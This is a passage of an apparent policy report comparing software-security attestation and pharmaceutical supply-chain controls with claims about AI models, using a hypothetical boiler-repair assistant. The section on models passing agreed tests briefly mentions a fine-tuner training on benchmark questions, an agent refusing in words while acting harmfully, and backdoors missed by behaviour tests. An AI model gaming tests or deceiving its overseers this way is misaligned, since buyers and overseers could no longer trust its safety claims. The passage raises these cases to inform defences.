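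The case is weaker evidence about ordinary buyers' power to reject limits. Few customers can respond to a usage policy by declaring the supplier a security risk, and a small builder that dislikes a developer's terms will usually have to accept them or find another supplier.

### Certifying only what the developer permits

Because it is hard to follow a model down the chain, a developer might prefer to certify only what it permits. Each later company would certify what it does with the model. The developer of the boiler model would sign a statement that its licence allows repair advice but not gas instructions for unqualified people, and the boiler maker would sign a statement of who can use its assistant and for what.

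This matches what each company knows. The developer knows its licence terms, and the boiler maker knows who can open its assistant. The developer's statement would also stay true after fine-tuning that makes a safety score useless, because the licence would still forbid the same uses.

Many open-weight licences already come close to this. Moonshot's K2 licence gives broad permission to use the model and disclaims every warranty, including any promise that the model is fit for a particular purpose.

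But nobody then has to check anything. The developer takes almost no risk by signing a statement of what it permits, because it decides that itself. The boiler maker's statement could be wrong, but the builder wants the sale and the host wants the traffic, so neither has much reason to question it. The developer might even prefer not to look for misuse, since not knowing about it can count in its favour, as it did in the Rytr case. Two companies could hold signed statements that contradict each other without anyone noticing until after an accident.

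The host seems best placed to compare the signed limits on use with actual use, since it sees the requests. Suppose a boiler maker has signed a statement that only registered engineers use its assistant, and the host has a copy. If one request in 200 plainly comes from a householder, a random sample of 600 requests would have about a 95% chance of including at least one.

A single odd request is weak evidence, because an engineer might have pasted in a customer's question, but it would justify asking the boiler maker about it. Software could do the sampling cheaply. The bigger drawback is the loss of privacy, since the host would be examining conversations that customers may have thought were between them and the boiler maker.

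Hosts are unlikely to volunteer for this. A developer could require it through the kind of agreement that Moonshot now demands for K3, and could also require the host to suspend a customer that won't explain itself. That would cover most large hosts, but not a deployer that downloads the weights and runs them privately. A regulator or an insurer would have to check that deployer.

Even with good checking, permission to use a model is a poor substitute for a safety claim. The developer may know that its model readily gives gas instructions to strangers, but the builder can't learn this from a licence that forbids the use. A builder that reads "no gas advice to unqualified people" might assume that the model will refuse such requests, when the developer has only promised to object if it doesn't. The developer should therefore publish its test results alongside its permissions, and the builder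 should test how the model handles each banned use.

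## What attestation achieved in software security

A boiler maker that cannot inspect a model has to decide how far to trust a signed statement about it. The US government had the same problem with ordinary software, and for several years tried to solve it by having sellers sign a statement about their own work.

### The American form

The malicious code in the breach behind this policy carried a valid signature. In 2020, Russian spies inserted it into Orion, a network management program, while its maker, SolarWinds, was building an update. SolarWinds signed the update as usual, up to 18,000 customers installed it, and the spies used it to get into several federal agencies.

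President Biden's May executive order, *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021), was partly a response to that breach, according to Akin Gump's *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Overhaul Software Supply Chain*. Biden wanted better ways of ensuring that products "function securely, and as intended". He also wanted suppliers to attest that they followed secure development practices, and this narrower aim became the basis for the form.

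In September 2022, the White House budget office told agencies to use only software whose producers could attest to a minimum set of practices. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) finished the attestation form in March 2024. From then, agencies had three months to collect forms for critical software and six months for the rest, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Approves Final CISA Secure Software Attestation Common Form* (2024).

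The chief executive had to sign, or an employee with authority to bind the company. Miller & Chevalier's *A New Test for Federal Contractors*, a law firm's guide to the form, lists four practices that the signer vouched for:

- The company builds its software in protected environments, with measures such as multi-factor authentication and regular logging.
- It makes a good-faith effort to keep its sources of code trustworthy.
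- It records where its own code and other suppliers' components came from, "to the greatest extent feasible".
- It checks for vulnerabilities continually and before each release, and has a way to handle reports of new ones.

A wilfully false answer could be a crime. But it would be hard to prove that a company had not made a good-faith effort, so the signer committed to less on the second and third practices than on the first and fourth. A company could also attach a report from an approved outside assessor, and then nobody had to sign. Miller & Chevalier thought attaching a report might reduce the company's legal risk.

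A company that couldn't attest to every practice could list the ones it lacked, explain how it limited the risk, and submit a plan to adopt them. If the agency was satisfied, it could keep using the software while it asked the budget office for an extension.

### Who signed for components

Commercial software usually contains a lot of code that the seller didn't write. Young (2023), in *Update to Memorandum M-22-18, Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain*, told agencies to collect an attestation form only from the producer of the finished product, because that company was "best positioned to ensure its security". The law firm Wiley's *What Does CISA's Secure Software Development Form Mean for Contractors?* (2024) notes that this rule appeared to spare producers from collecting attestations from their own suppliers.

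The producer had to take steps to limit the risk from components. But it attested to secure development only for code it had written itself, as Miller & Chevalier point out, so often nobody attested to how a component was made. If the boiler assistant had fallen under this rule, the company selling the finished product would have signed for its own code and for the care it took in choosing a model, while the developer, the tuning service and the host would not have had to sign anything.

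Young, who directed the budget office, also exempted free, publicly available software. Users of such software cannot negotiate with its producer, so agencies could not realistically get a signature, but they still had to assess the risk themselves. A builder that downloads an open-weight model is in much the same position.

### How the experiment ended

The government collected the forms but had no routine way to check whether they were true. In January 2025, days before he left office, Biden signed a second order to fix this. The order states that some suppliers commit to good practices "yet do not fix well-known exploitable vulnerabilities in their software" (Federal Register, 2025).

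Under the new plan, suppliers would have filed evidence with their forms. CISA would have checked every form for completeness and tested a sample against the evidence. The National Cyber Director, a White House official, would have published the results by company and software version and could have referred failures to the attorney general.

None of this happened, because President Trump deleted the plan on 6 June 2025 in the White House's *Sustaining Select Efforts to Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Cyber Order Changes Biden EO 14144* (2025) confirms that the deletion removed every improvement Biden had made to the attestation scheme. Rules to put secure development requirements into federal contracts were also still pending that month, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Rapid Reaction*.

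The budget office withdrew the attestation requirement on 23 January 2026. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, Vought (2026) called the scheme "unproven and burdensome". He argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security, diverted agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs, and ignored insecure hardware.

Agencies can still choose to use the form. They may also write contracts that entitle them to a bill of materials on request. Vought adds that a cloud platform's bill of materials should describe the environment actually running. A builder could usefully ask its host for the same.

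"Unproven" is a fair description, but the same administration had cancelled the sampling that might have shown whether the forms were true. The requirement covered the full range of software for only about 16 months, so it remains unknown whether signing the forms made software safer. Biden's complaint about unfixed flaws suggests that a company could sign and still sell software with well-known flaws.

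### When a false statement cost money

A false statement about security can be expensive when the federal government is the customer. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so an officer who signs without checking the facts is also at risk. Anyone who knows of the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered.

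In July 2025, Illumina, the dominant maker of gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies machines with vulnerable software from 2016 to 2023 and falsely represented that the software met recognised security standards, according to the Justice Department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*. Inside Privacy's *Latest Cybersecurity False Claims Act Settlement with Diagnostics Provider* reports that the government considered the claims false whether or not anyone had broken into a machine. Illumina denied the allegations, according to MedTech Dive, and no court ruled on them.

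According to the government, the victims were the agencies that had paid for secure machines and received insecure ones. The government got most of the settlement money, and Erica Lenore, the former Illumina director who had brought the case, received $1.9 million. The settlement paid nothing to the people whose genetic data went through the machines.

A smaller case shows how wrong a self-assessment can be. LOGZONE, an Alabama company, had Navy contracts that required it to meet a standard with 110 security requirements. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one to five for each requirement it fails, down to a minimum of −203. LOGZONE gave itself a perfect 110 in October 2021. Government assessors gave it −170 in 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *Defense contractor settles cybersecurity False Claims Act allegations* (2026).

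Some of that gap could have developed between the two assessments, although the government alleged that LOGZONE had fallen short since May 2021. The company agreed to pay $507,144, half of it restitution. The case began with the government's own assessment, according to Crowell & Moring's *Logged Out*. An insider had exposed Illumina, so neither company was caught because someone reviewed what it had signed.

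The law firm Alston & Bird describes a payment of twice the restitution as typical of these settlements. Suppose a company gains G by lying and pays mG if the government catches it. If p is the chance of being caught, lying loses money on average only when

p × mG > G, or p > 1/m.

To deter lying, the government would have to catch more than half of the liars at double damages (m = 2), or more than a third at the full triple damages. The real threshold is probably lower, because a company also risks legal fees, lost contracts and prosecution, and its gain may be smaller than the government's loss. Still, payments of this size deter lying only if audits and informers are fairly common.

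Companies without a federal contract can be liable too. The Justice Department's *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234* alleges that Swiss Automation, which machined parts for defence contractors, caused false claims by failing to protect drawings of those parts. A buyer can also inherit liability. Mayer Brown (2026) describes an $8.4 million settlement in which a company that had bought a contractor's cybersecurity business became liable as its successor. A company that buys a small fine-tuner should therefore find out what the fine-tuner has signed.

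Enforcement has continued since the budget office dropped its form. In September 2026, Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay just over $2 million to resolve similar allegations about a defence contract, according to Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement Reinforces Cybersecurity*. But Illumina's and LOGZONE's payments concerned older standards and contract terms, so they don't show that CISA's form had any legal force.

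### SolarWinds' security statement

SolarWinds published a "Security Statement" on its website describing its password rules, access controls and other protections. In October 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company and its head of security, Timothy Brown, alleging that they had misled investors about the company's security.

In July 2024, a judge dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds and its CISO but let the claims about the Security Statement proceed. Perkins Coie's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO* explains that the judge regarded the company's other public statements from before the attack as puffery, meaning praise too vague to sue over. A company that says "we take security seriously" therefore faces less legal risk than one that describes its password rules. The AI LEAD Act's warranty rule would give model developers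 the same reason to be vague.

The SEC dropped the case on 20 November 2025, before any court had decided whether the Security Statement was false, and cannot bring it again. Its release, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), said only that the SEC was exercising its discretion and that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case.

The alleged victims were investors. The SEC's case recovered nothing for them, although shareholders had settled their own lawsuit for $26 million in 2022. Customers were the most likely readers of a page about security, but neither case was about their losses.

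### The defence department's chain

The US defence department has moved towards outside checks. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) has three levels, and which one applies depends on the information a contractor handles.

| Level | Information | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information that isn't for the public | 15 | The contractor, every year |
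| 2 | Sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical drawings | 110 | The contractor or an accredited outside assessor, every three years |
| 3 | The same kind of information, where the department expects more capable attackers | 110, plus 24 more | An outside assessor for the first 110, then the government, every three years |

The department states the required level in the contract, and a company that hasn't reached it can't win the work. A senior company official then has to affirm every year that the company still complies. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *DOJ Doubles Down on Contractor Cyber Compliance Scrutiny*, the scheme is likely to increase contractors' liability, since each affirmation is another statement that could be false.

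The main contractor must also pass the requirement down to its subcontractors. A subcontractor that handles only ordinary contract information needs Level 1. If the main contract requires an outside assessment at Level 2, any subcontractor that receives the sensitive information needs one too. Companies that sell only off-the-shelf products are exempt. The main contractor can't look up a subcontractor's record in the government database, so it must ask the subcontractor for proof.

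The department is phasing the scheme in. Self-assessments began to appear in contracts in November 2025, and outside assessments at Level 2 are scheduled to follow from 10 November 2026. It is too early to know how well the outside assessors work, but they should catch a company like LOGZONE, since even a provisional pass at Level 2 requires 88 points and a plan to fix the remaining faults within 180 days.

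CMMC sensibly requires a signature from each company that handles the information it protects. A similar rule for the boiler assistant could require one from each company that influences its gas advice. That would include the tuning service and the host, but not the company that designed the logo. But defence contractors can all work from one list of requirements because each has a computer network to protect. The companies in a model chain do different jobs, so each would need its own list.

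### SOC 2 and the supplier's supplier

Private buyers of software services often ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on the vendor's controls, the measures that protect its systems and data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes the criteria, and the vendor chooses controls to meet them. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

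Most companies that need a report depend on other suppliers. Suppose the host of the boiler model rents machines in another company's data centre. The host's auditor can also examine the data centre's controls if the data centre cooperates. More often, the host leaves those controls out of the audit, which auditors call the carve-out method. The report then lists the controls the host assumes the data centre has, such as locked doors and a record of visitors.

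A careful builder would have to obtain the data centre's own report, find the matching controls and check whether the data centre's auditor found any failures. If that report ends in June and the host's ends in December, the builder may get only an unaudited letter for the months between, in which the data centre says that nothing important has changed. The data centre may also have carved out a supplier of its own.

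SOC 2 reports also list what the customer has to do. The host's report might assume that the builder deletes the accounts of employees who leave. If the builder doesn't, a former employee could replace the boiler model's instructions even if every control at the host works.

Anyone making a claim about a model could write down their assumptions in the same way. The host might state that it converted the file correctly and assumes someone else will test the 4-bit version for dangerous gas advice. The builder could then see that the test still had to be done. Otherwise, the builder might think the host's certificate covered it.

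But a list of assumptions protects nobody unless someone checks that they hold. Every report in a chain could be accurate even though each company assumed that another was doing a necessary test. Each company also chooses and pays its own auditor, and a buyer who asks only whether a report exists gives neither the company nor the auditor much reason to look closely.

### The EU makes the manufacturer answer for the whole product

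The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most hardware and software that can connect to a network. Whoever sells a product under its own name is the manufacturer and is responsible for the security of the whole product, including parts that other companies made. The manufacturer may not sell a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities, the fault Biden found in some suppliers that had committed to good practices. It must also handle new vulnerabilities during a support period, normally at least five years.

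The manufacturer must take care when choosing components, including free ones. It might check whether a component gets regular security updates, search for it in a vulnerability database, or test it. If it finds a vulnerability in a component, it must tell whoever maintains the component and deal with the problem in its own product, without waiting for a volunteer to do so.

The European Commission may set up voluntary programmes in which developers, users or other parties attest to the security of open-source software. Such an attestation could help a manufacturer show that it had checked a component carefully, but the manufacturer would still be responsible for the product. This seems a better use of attestations than the American scheme made, because a manufacturer that will be held responsible if an attestation is wrong has a reason to read it.

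The Act also covers changes made after a product is on the market. A company that substantially modifies someone else's product and then sells the result becomes the manufacturer of the part it affected, or of the whole product if the change affects the security of the whole. Whether a change is substantial depends on its effect and on whether it alters the product's purpose, so a change that took little work can count. This test suits fine-tuning better than the AI Act's one-third rule, although somebody still has to measure the effect.

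Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers assess most products themselves, and outside bodies examine only some of the more sensitive kinds, such as firewalls. Serious breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting since 11 September 2026, but the main duties start on 11 December 2027. Nobody can yet say whether the Act works better than the American attestation form.

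The Act would cover a boiler with a control app. If the boiler maker built the assistant into that app, the maker would probably have to check the assistant and its model as components for security flaws, such as a way for strangers to take control of the boiler. The Act wasn't written to address safety problems such as bad advice about a gas valve.

### From secure practices to safe behaviour

Most of these schemes concern how a company works, not whether its product is safe. CISA's form shows the difference especially clearly, because a tuning service could truthfully attest to a version of all four practices for the boiler model even if the model were unsafe.

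| Practice on the form | The tuning service's version | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Protected development environments | Only authorised staff can start a training run or touch the weights | The authorised run weakens the model's refusals |
| Trusted sources of code | It verified the developer's signature on version 2 | Version 2 already gave strangers gas instructions |
| Records of where components came from | It kept a list of all 300 manuals | The manuals were for engineers |
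| Vulnerability checks before release | It scanned the files for malicious code | Nobody asked the model about gas valves |

The last practice comes closest to a claim about behaviour, because a company could interpret "vulnerability" to include dangerous answers. But software engineers usually know what counts as a vulnerability, and they can often find the faulty line, fix it and check that the fix works. A model's bad advice may not come from a faulty line, and retraining the model to stop giving it could cause a new problem elsewhere. CISA's form also specified no test or failure rate, and a safety claim needs both.

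Claims about practices have the advantage of lasting. CISA's form covered future versions of a company's software until the company told agencies that its practices had changed. That is reasonable for a promise to use multi-factor authentication, which can stay true through many updates, but a model's score on the gas test may no longer hold after a single update. If a developer based its attestation on the software form, buyers might apply version 2's refusal score to version 3 without anybody testing version 3.

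Secure practices also reduce some risks that behaviour tests are likely to miss. A tester could ask thousands of questions without hitting the rare phrase that triggers a backdoor, but limiting who can alter the weights makes it less likely that anyone planted one. The boiler builder would therefore want the tuning service to make claims about both its practices and the model's behaviour.

A small builder would also need a way to catch a false answer. The defence department could send its own assessors to LOGZONE, and the government rewards people who report fraud against it. A small builder has neither safeguard by default, but it could put a right to audit in its contract with the tuning service, or pay an independent tester to repeat the gas test on a few files chosen without warning.

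## What certificates and tracing achieved in pharmaceuticals

American law makes drug makers repeat some of their suppliers' tests. Suppliers normally send a certificate of analysis with each ingredient they ship. The certificate identifies the lot (one production batch with its own number) and lists the supplier's tests, the limits the ingredient had to meet and the results. It serves much the same purpose as a signed claim that a model refused 97 of 100 dangerous requests.

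Section 211.84 of the federal drug regulations (eCFR, *Testing and approval or rejection of components, drug product containers, and closures*) limits how far a drug maker may rely on a supplier's certificate. The drug maker must keep each lot out of production until its own quality unit releases it. It can test the lot fully itself, or it can accept the supplier's results if it runs at least one test to confirm the ingredient's identity. If it accepts the supplier's results, it must also validate them "at appropriate intervals", usually by repeating the full tests on an occasional lot. Packaging gets a lighter check, and the Food and Drug Administration's *Questions and Answers on Current Good Manufacturing Practice Requirements* confirms that a drug maker can accept containers based on a certificate and a visual check.

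The builder of the boiler assistant could copy this rule. It would compare hashes to identify every file it received, which is more reliable than identifying an ingredient by any chemical test. It would also occasionally repeat the developer's gas test.

Occasional testing is slow to catch a bad supplier, though. Suppose one lot in 20 is bad and the drug maker fully tests one lot in ten. After 200 lots, it has tested 20, and the chance that it has found a bad one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. By then about ten bad lots have arrived, and most have probably gone into medicines. The chance is lower still if the full test can't detect a bad lot, as turned out to be the case with heparin.

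### A named person for every batch

In the EU, a company cannot sell a batch of medicine until a Qualified Person has certified it. The Qualified Person is a named individual, often a pharmacist or chemist, with the qualifications and experience that EU law requires. Under the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), the certificate means that the batch complies with good manufacturing practice (rules on matters such as hygiene, records and testing) and with the terms on which regulators approved the drug.

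No one can watch every step of a supply chain that crosses several continents, so the Qualified Person has to do only a few tasks personally, such as recording the certificate in a register. Trained staff or other companies can do another 21 tasks, but the Qualified Person must make sure they get done. Several of those tasks would also suit the supply chain of an AI model. For example, someone has to document the active ingredient's whole supply chain, preferably as a diagram, and someone has to assess the effect of any change to how the company makes or tests the drug.

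The Qualified Person who certifies a batch can rely on other people's work only under certain conditions. If several EU factories work on the batch, a Qualified Person at each one confirms what that factory did, and a written agreement sets out who is responsible for what. If an outside auditor has inspected a factory, the certifying Qualified Person must ensure that someone has assessed and approved the report in writing, and must know about any critical findings before certifying the batch. Imported medicines also need a new laboratory analysis inside the EU, unless the EU has a suitable agreement with the exporting country.

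Under this system, each factory signs for its own work, much as CoSAI recommends for models, but one person also signs for the finished batch. The company that holds the drug's approval keeps ultimate responsibility for its safety. For the boiler assistant, an engineer at the builder could do the Qualified Person's job. She would read the developer's test replies, the tuning record and the host's conversion record, and refuse to release the assistant until somebody had run the gas test on the 4-bit file. She would have less power than a real Qualified Person, because an ingredient supplier that refuses an audit risks losing its European customers, while the developer of a free model may not know the builder exists.

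### What each seller tells the next

The US Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 covers the journey from the drug maker to the pharmacy. Each time a medicine changes owner, the seller passes on transaction information, which includes the product, the lot number, the date, and the names of buyer and seller. It also supplies a transaction statement, in which it declares, among other things, that:

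- it is authorised to trade in medicines
- it bought the product from an authorised company
- it did not knowingly ship a suspect product
- it did not knowingly provide false transaction information

Companies in the drug supply chain may deal only with others that are authorised. To be authorised, a manufacturer must register with the FDA, and a wholesaler or pharmacy must hold a licence. Each package has a barcode containing a product code, serial number, lot number and expiry date, as Freyr Solutions' *DSCSA Final Compliance Deadline for Small Dispensers* explains.

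Congress wanted the whole industry to trace individual packages electronically by November 2023, but the FDA has repeatedly allowed more time. Its general exemptions for manufacturers, wholesalers and larger pharmacies ended in stages during 2025. Small pharmacies had until 27 November 2026. On 6 August, the FDA extended their exemption by a year, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *A Refill on Relief*. The exemption applies automatically to any pharmacy whose owner has 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and pharmacy technicians.

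FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* says the agency needs the extra time to finish assessing small pharmacies and to consult the public. *Pharmacies speak up on DSCSA* (2026), from the pharmacists' association NCPA, reminds members that these pharmacies must still deal with authorised companies, investigate suspect products and keep access to transaction data. By November 2027, they must also exchange the data electronically and trace each package, according to *FDA Provides a Little Breathing Room for Small Dispensers*, from the wholesaler Morris & Dickson.

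Full tracing will therefore arrive at least 14 years after the law passed, and the smallest companies have needed the most time. Small AI builders would probably struggle with a similar duty unless model repositories and hosts produced the records for them.

The system also covers less than its name suggests. A transaction statement is a claim about where a medicine came from and includes no test results. The Act applies only to finished medicines, so it doesn't require anyone to trace their ingredients. If it had been in force in 2007, it would have helped the FDA identify which pharmacies had received a particular lot of heparin, but not which workshop had made the raw material.

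### The heparin contamination

Hospitals give heparin to dialysis and heart surgery patients to prevent blood clots. More than half of the world's supply comes from pig intestines in China. *Response to Heparin Contamination Helped Protect Public Health* (2010), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes a supply chain in which small workshops extracted crude heparin, consolidators combined lots from different workshops, and manufacturers bought the combined lots and refined them into the active ingredient. Baxter, which sold about half of America's heparin, bought its active ingredient from Scientific Protein Laboratories (SPL), a Wisconsin company with a plant in Changzhou, China.

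In January 2008, the FDA learned that dialysis patients were having severe allergic reactions. Baxter recalled nine lots that month and nearly all its heparin on 29 February. The FDA and Baxter had delayed the larger recall until the FDA was sure the other main manufacturer could supply the country. A developer would face a similar problem if it had to withdraw a model that 200 repair assistants relied on.

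In March, scientists identified the contaminant as over-sulphated chondroitin sulphate, a cheap substance used for arthritis that somebody had chemically altered to resemble heparin. FDA investigators believe that Chinese makers of crude heparin added it to cut costs. *Crude Heparin Preparations Unveil the Presence of Structurally Diverse Oversulfated Contaminants* also found evidence that such contaminants were added deliberately, early in production. Tests on stored samples showed that adulterated crude heparin had entered the global supply as early as May 2006.

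The adulteration of heparin went unnoticed because the standard test measured only potency, meaning how well a sample slowed clotting. *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* (Devlin, Mycroft-West and colleagues, 2019) explains that the adulterant also slowed clotting, so impure samples passed a test that relied on the assumption that any contaminant would make heparin weaker. The rule that drug makers must test an ingredient's identity did not help without a test that could tell the two substances apart. *Quantitative Analysis of Impurities in Unfractionated Heparin of Bovine Origin* suggests that the lack of specific tests may have created the opportunity for the fraud.

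### What the inspectors missed

The FDA should have inspected the Changzhou plant in 2004, when the plant began making the refined ingredient, but the agency misidentified the facility, according to PharmTech's *FDA Inspection Program Under Scrutiny*. In the 20 months before the crisis, the FDA inspected no Chinese heparin companies. Baxter said it had inspected the plant within the previous six months, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *FDA never inspected China maker of Baxter's heparin*. The inspection evidently did not find the adulteration, which probably happened before the material reached the plant.

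Nelson (2008) told a House committee that when FDA inspectors finally went, in February 2008, they visited both the plant and its two suppliers of crude heparin. In its warning letter, the FDA said the plant had used unclean tanks, accepted material from unacceptable vendors and had no way to remove impurities, according to PBS News Hour's *FDA Links Heparin Deaths to Contaminated Chinese Supply* (2008). These faults would have been worth finding earlier, but a plant without them could still have bought adulterated heparin and passed it on.

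FDA inspections of two Chinese consolidators found little because both companies refused full access, and one kept inspectors out of its laboratory and records. The FDA classified both inspections as "no action indicated", the same result it gives a company where it finds nothing wrong. A buyer who saw only that result could easily have been reassured. Anyone who certifies a model should therefore state what they were not allowed to examine, such as the training data.

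### How many people died

The number of deaths is uncertain. *Heparins Sourced From Bovine and Porcine Mucosa Gain Exclusive Monographs* gives 81, while Devlin and colleagues put it at more than 100 in North America alone. *Heparin Mimetics* cites 246 recorded deaths among patients who received heparin during the crisis, but describes the connection only as potential.

The FDA examined 94 reports of deaths and judged that heparin was a "probable or likely" cause of three. It could not tell whether those three patients had received contaminated heparin, because their reports did not include lot numbers. GAO found lot numbers in only 13 of the 94 reports. Many of the patients had already been very ill.

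The evidence on allergic reactions is much better. Researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compared 21 dialysis centres that reported reactions with 23 that did not, and found a significant association between the reactions and Baxter's heparin. Most people who received the adulterant probably had no reaction. *Complement C1 Esterase Inhibitor Levels Linked to Infections* notes that companies had probably distributed millions of contaminated doses, yet doctors and patients reported only hundreds of reactions.

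A complaint that doesn't identify the model's version is the equivalent of a drug complaint without a lot number. If the boiler assistant hurt several people over a winter when the host changed the file twice, an investigator would need to know which file produced each answer. The builder could log the file's hash and the version of its instructions with every reply. This would cost almost nothing, but the host would have to report the hash honestly.

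### Who paid

Patients and their families filed hundreds of lawsuits. The defendants in the federal cases included Baxter, SPL and SPL's Changzhou company, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio's *Pretrial Order Number 18*. A state jury in Illinois returned the first verdict in June 2011, awarding $625,000 for pain and suffering to the estate of Steven Johansen. He had died after receiving low doses of contaminated heparin during dialysis and then a higher dose, according to the Daily Herald's *Jury awards estate of man given contaminated drug*. Both Baxter and SPL were liable.

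Other claimants had more trouble proving that the drug had caused their injuries. In the federal cases, the defendants asked the court to dismiss several categories of claims, including those from patients with no evidence of symptoms within an hour of a dose. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio granted part of the request in *In re Heparin Prods. Liab. Litig.* (2011), and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2014.

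Whoever added the adulterant apparently never paid any of the victims. The FDA could not trace the original source. Chinese officials denied that the contamination had happened in China and refused to let the agency run a criminal investigation there. Victims could sue Baxter and SPL because both were established American companies. In the boiler case, the burned customer would likewise sue the boiler maker first, because its name is on the assistant, even if an untraceable uploader had tampered with the model.

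### A model that passes the agreed test

The potency test and a refusal benchmark both measure something that usually accompanies safety, so a product can pass without being safe. For example, a fine-tuner can train its model on the benchmark's questions, and an agent can refuse in writing while it carries out the harmful action.

After the crisis, the organisation that sets American drug standards added two kinds of test for heparin. One uses magnetic resonance to look for 16 characteristic signals of genuine heparin, and the other separates a sample into its components. Devlin and colleagues point out that each can detect things the other misses. A model's buyer could similarly use several checks together, testing its written replies, checking its tool calls and comparing its weights with those of the supposed parent model.

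The revised standard also limits the mix of chain lengths in heparin, partly to stop companies from blending failed lots with good ones. Developers could similarly hide a model's failures in an average score. An assistant could score 97% on household repair questions overall because it answers timer and thermostat questions perfectly, while failing most questions about gas. A safety claim should therefore give the gas score separately.

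Devlin and colleagues warn that the new screening focuses on the contaminant from 2008 and could miss a different one. AI companies could easily make the same mistake if, after a gas accident, they added gas questions to their benchmarks but overlooked bad advice about electrical wiring. Some questions should come from people who have not seen the existing test.

### Warning the doctor

American drug law also has rules on who must warn whom, which could help decide who is responsible for the warnings in a model card.

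In most states, a prescription drug's maker meets its duty to warn patients by adequately warning their doctors. Courts call the doctor a "learned intermediary" because the doctor understands the warning, knows the patient and decides whether to prescribe the drug. A developer whose model card warned that the model gives unreliable gas advice might similarly argue that it had warned the builder, and that the builder should have protected the householder.

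The comparison is weak in the boiler case. The builder doesn't owe each customer the kind of duty a doctor owes a patient, may know nothing about gas, and doesn't review the assistant's answers before the customer sees them. The argument would be stronger if only registered engineers used the assistant, because they could judge each answer before acting on it. But the warning would then have to reach the engineers, and it wouldn't if it appeared only in a model card that only the builder reads.

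### Labels that a company cannot change

In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), two women sued the manufacturers of generic versions of a stomach drug after taking them and developing a serious movement disorder. They argued that state law required the manufacturers to give a stronger warning. The US Supreme Court ruled against them by five votes to four because federal law required a generic drug's label to match the brand-name label, so the manufacturers could not have strengthened the warning on their own.

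Two years earlier, the Court had allowed a similar claim against a brand-name manufacturer, which could strengthen its own label. A patient's right to sue might therefore depend on which version the pharmacist supplied. The Court acknowledged that this distinction "makes little sense" from the women's point of view.

A fine-tuner that copies the developer's model card would have trouble using this defence. No law requires it to keep the card unchanged, and a licence that required this would probably still let it publish its own test results alongside the card. If the copied card says that the model refuses 97 of 100 dangerous requests and the tuned version refuses 81, the ruling's reasoning supports holding the fine-tuner responsible, because it could have corrected the figure.

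A host that displays the developer's card under a contract has a slightly better excuse, but it agreed to the contract and could have insisted on adding a note that it serves a 4-bit version.

### Labels that other companies copy

The *Mensing* ruling left many patients who took generic drugs with nobody to sue over a poor warning. In *T.H. v. Novartis* (2017), California's Supreme Court gave them another company to sue. A pregnant woman had taken a generic version of terbutaline, an asthma drug that doctors also used to delay premature labour. Her twins claimed it had harmed their developing brains. Novartis had once owned the brand-name version, but sold it about six years before the mother took the generic.

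The court let the twins' claim against Novartis proceed. It reasoned that a brand-name manufacturer controls the warning, knows that generic manufacturers must copy it, and can therefore foresee that a poor warning will hurt people who take the generic versions. The justices agreed on this point but split four to three over whether Novartis could still be responsible after selling its rights to the drug. Most other American courts that have considered the question have refused to hold a company liable for a drug it did not make.

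Applied to models, this reasoning would make a developer responsible for some of the content of derivatives' cards. Suppose the developer knew from its own tests that the model readily guided strangers through gas work, but left this out of the card. The developer could foresee that fine-tuners would repeat the omission and that many of their models would have the same fault. It might remain responsible even after withdrawing the original model, because derivatives and their copied cards would still circulate.

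The reasoning works less well for test scores. A generic drug has the same active ingredient as the original, so a warning that is right for one is usually right for the other. The developer's claim of 97 refusals is true of the original model and becomes misleading only when the fine-tuner attaches it to a changed one. Fine-tuners also don't have to copy the developer's card, and many publish a much shorter one, so even a good warning may be left out.

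### Why suppliers stopped selling to implant makers

In the 1980s, a Texas company called Vitek made jaw implants that contained Teflon from the chemical company DuPont. Many of the implants broke down and damaged patients' bones. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont instead, although each implant contained only a few cents' worth of its Teflon. DuPont won nearly all the cases, but its defence cost tens of millions of dollars.

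DuPont and several other suppliers then stopped or restricted sales of materials for permanent implants. Implants brought them little revenue, and one wave of lawsuits could cost far more than they would ever earn from that business. Manufacturers of devices such as pacemakers and artificial blood vessels worried about running out of materials.

Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998, which protects companies that supply raw materials or components for implants from patients' lawsuits. A supplier can still be sued if it also made or sold the implant, or if it caused the harm by supplying something that didn't match the contract or the specifications it had agreed to, published or given to the buyer. A supplier can ask the court to dismiss it from a case before it has to spend much on its defence, but the court can bring it back after a judgment if its negligence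 or deliberate wrongdoing contributed to the harm.

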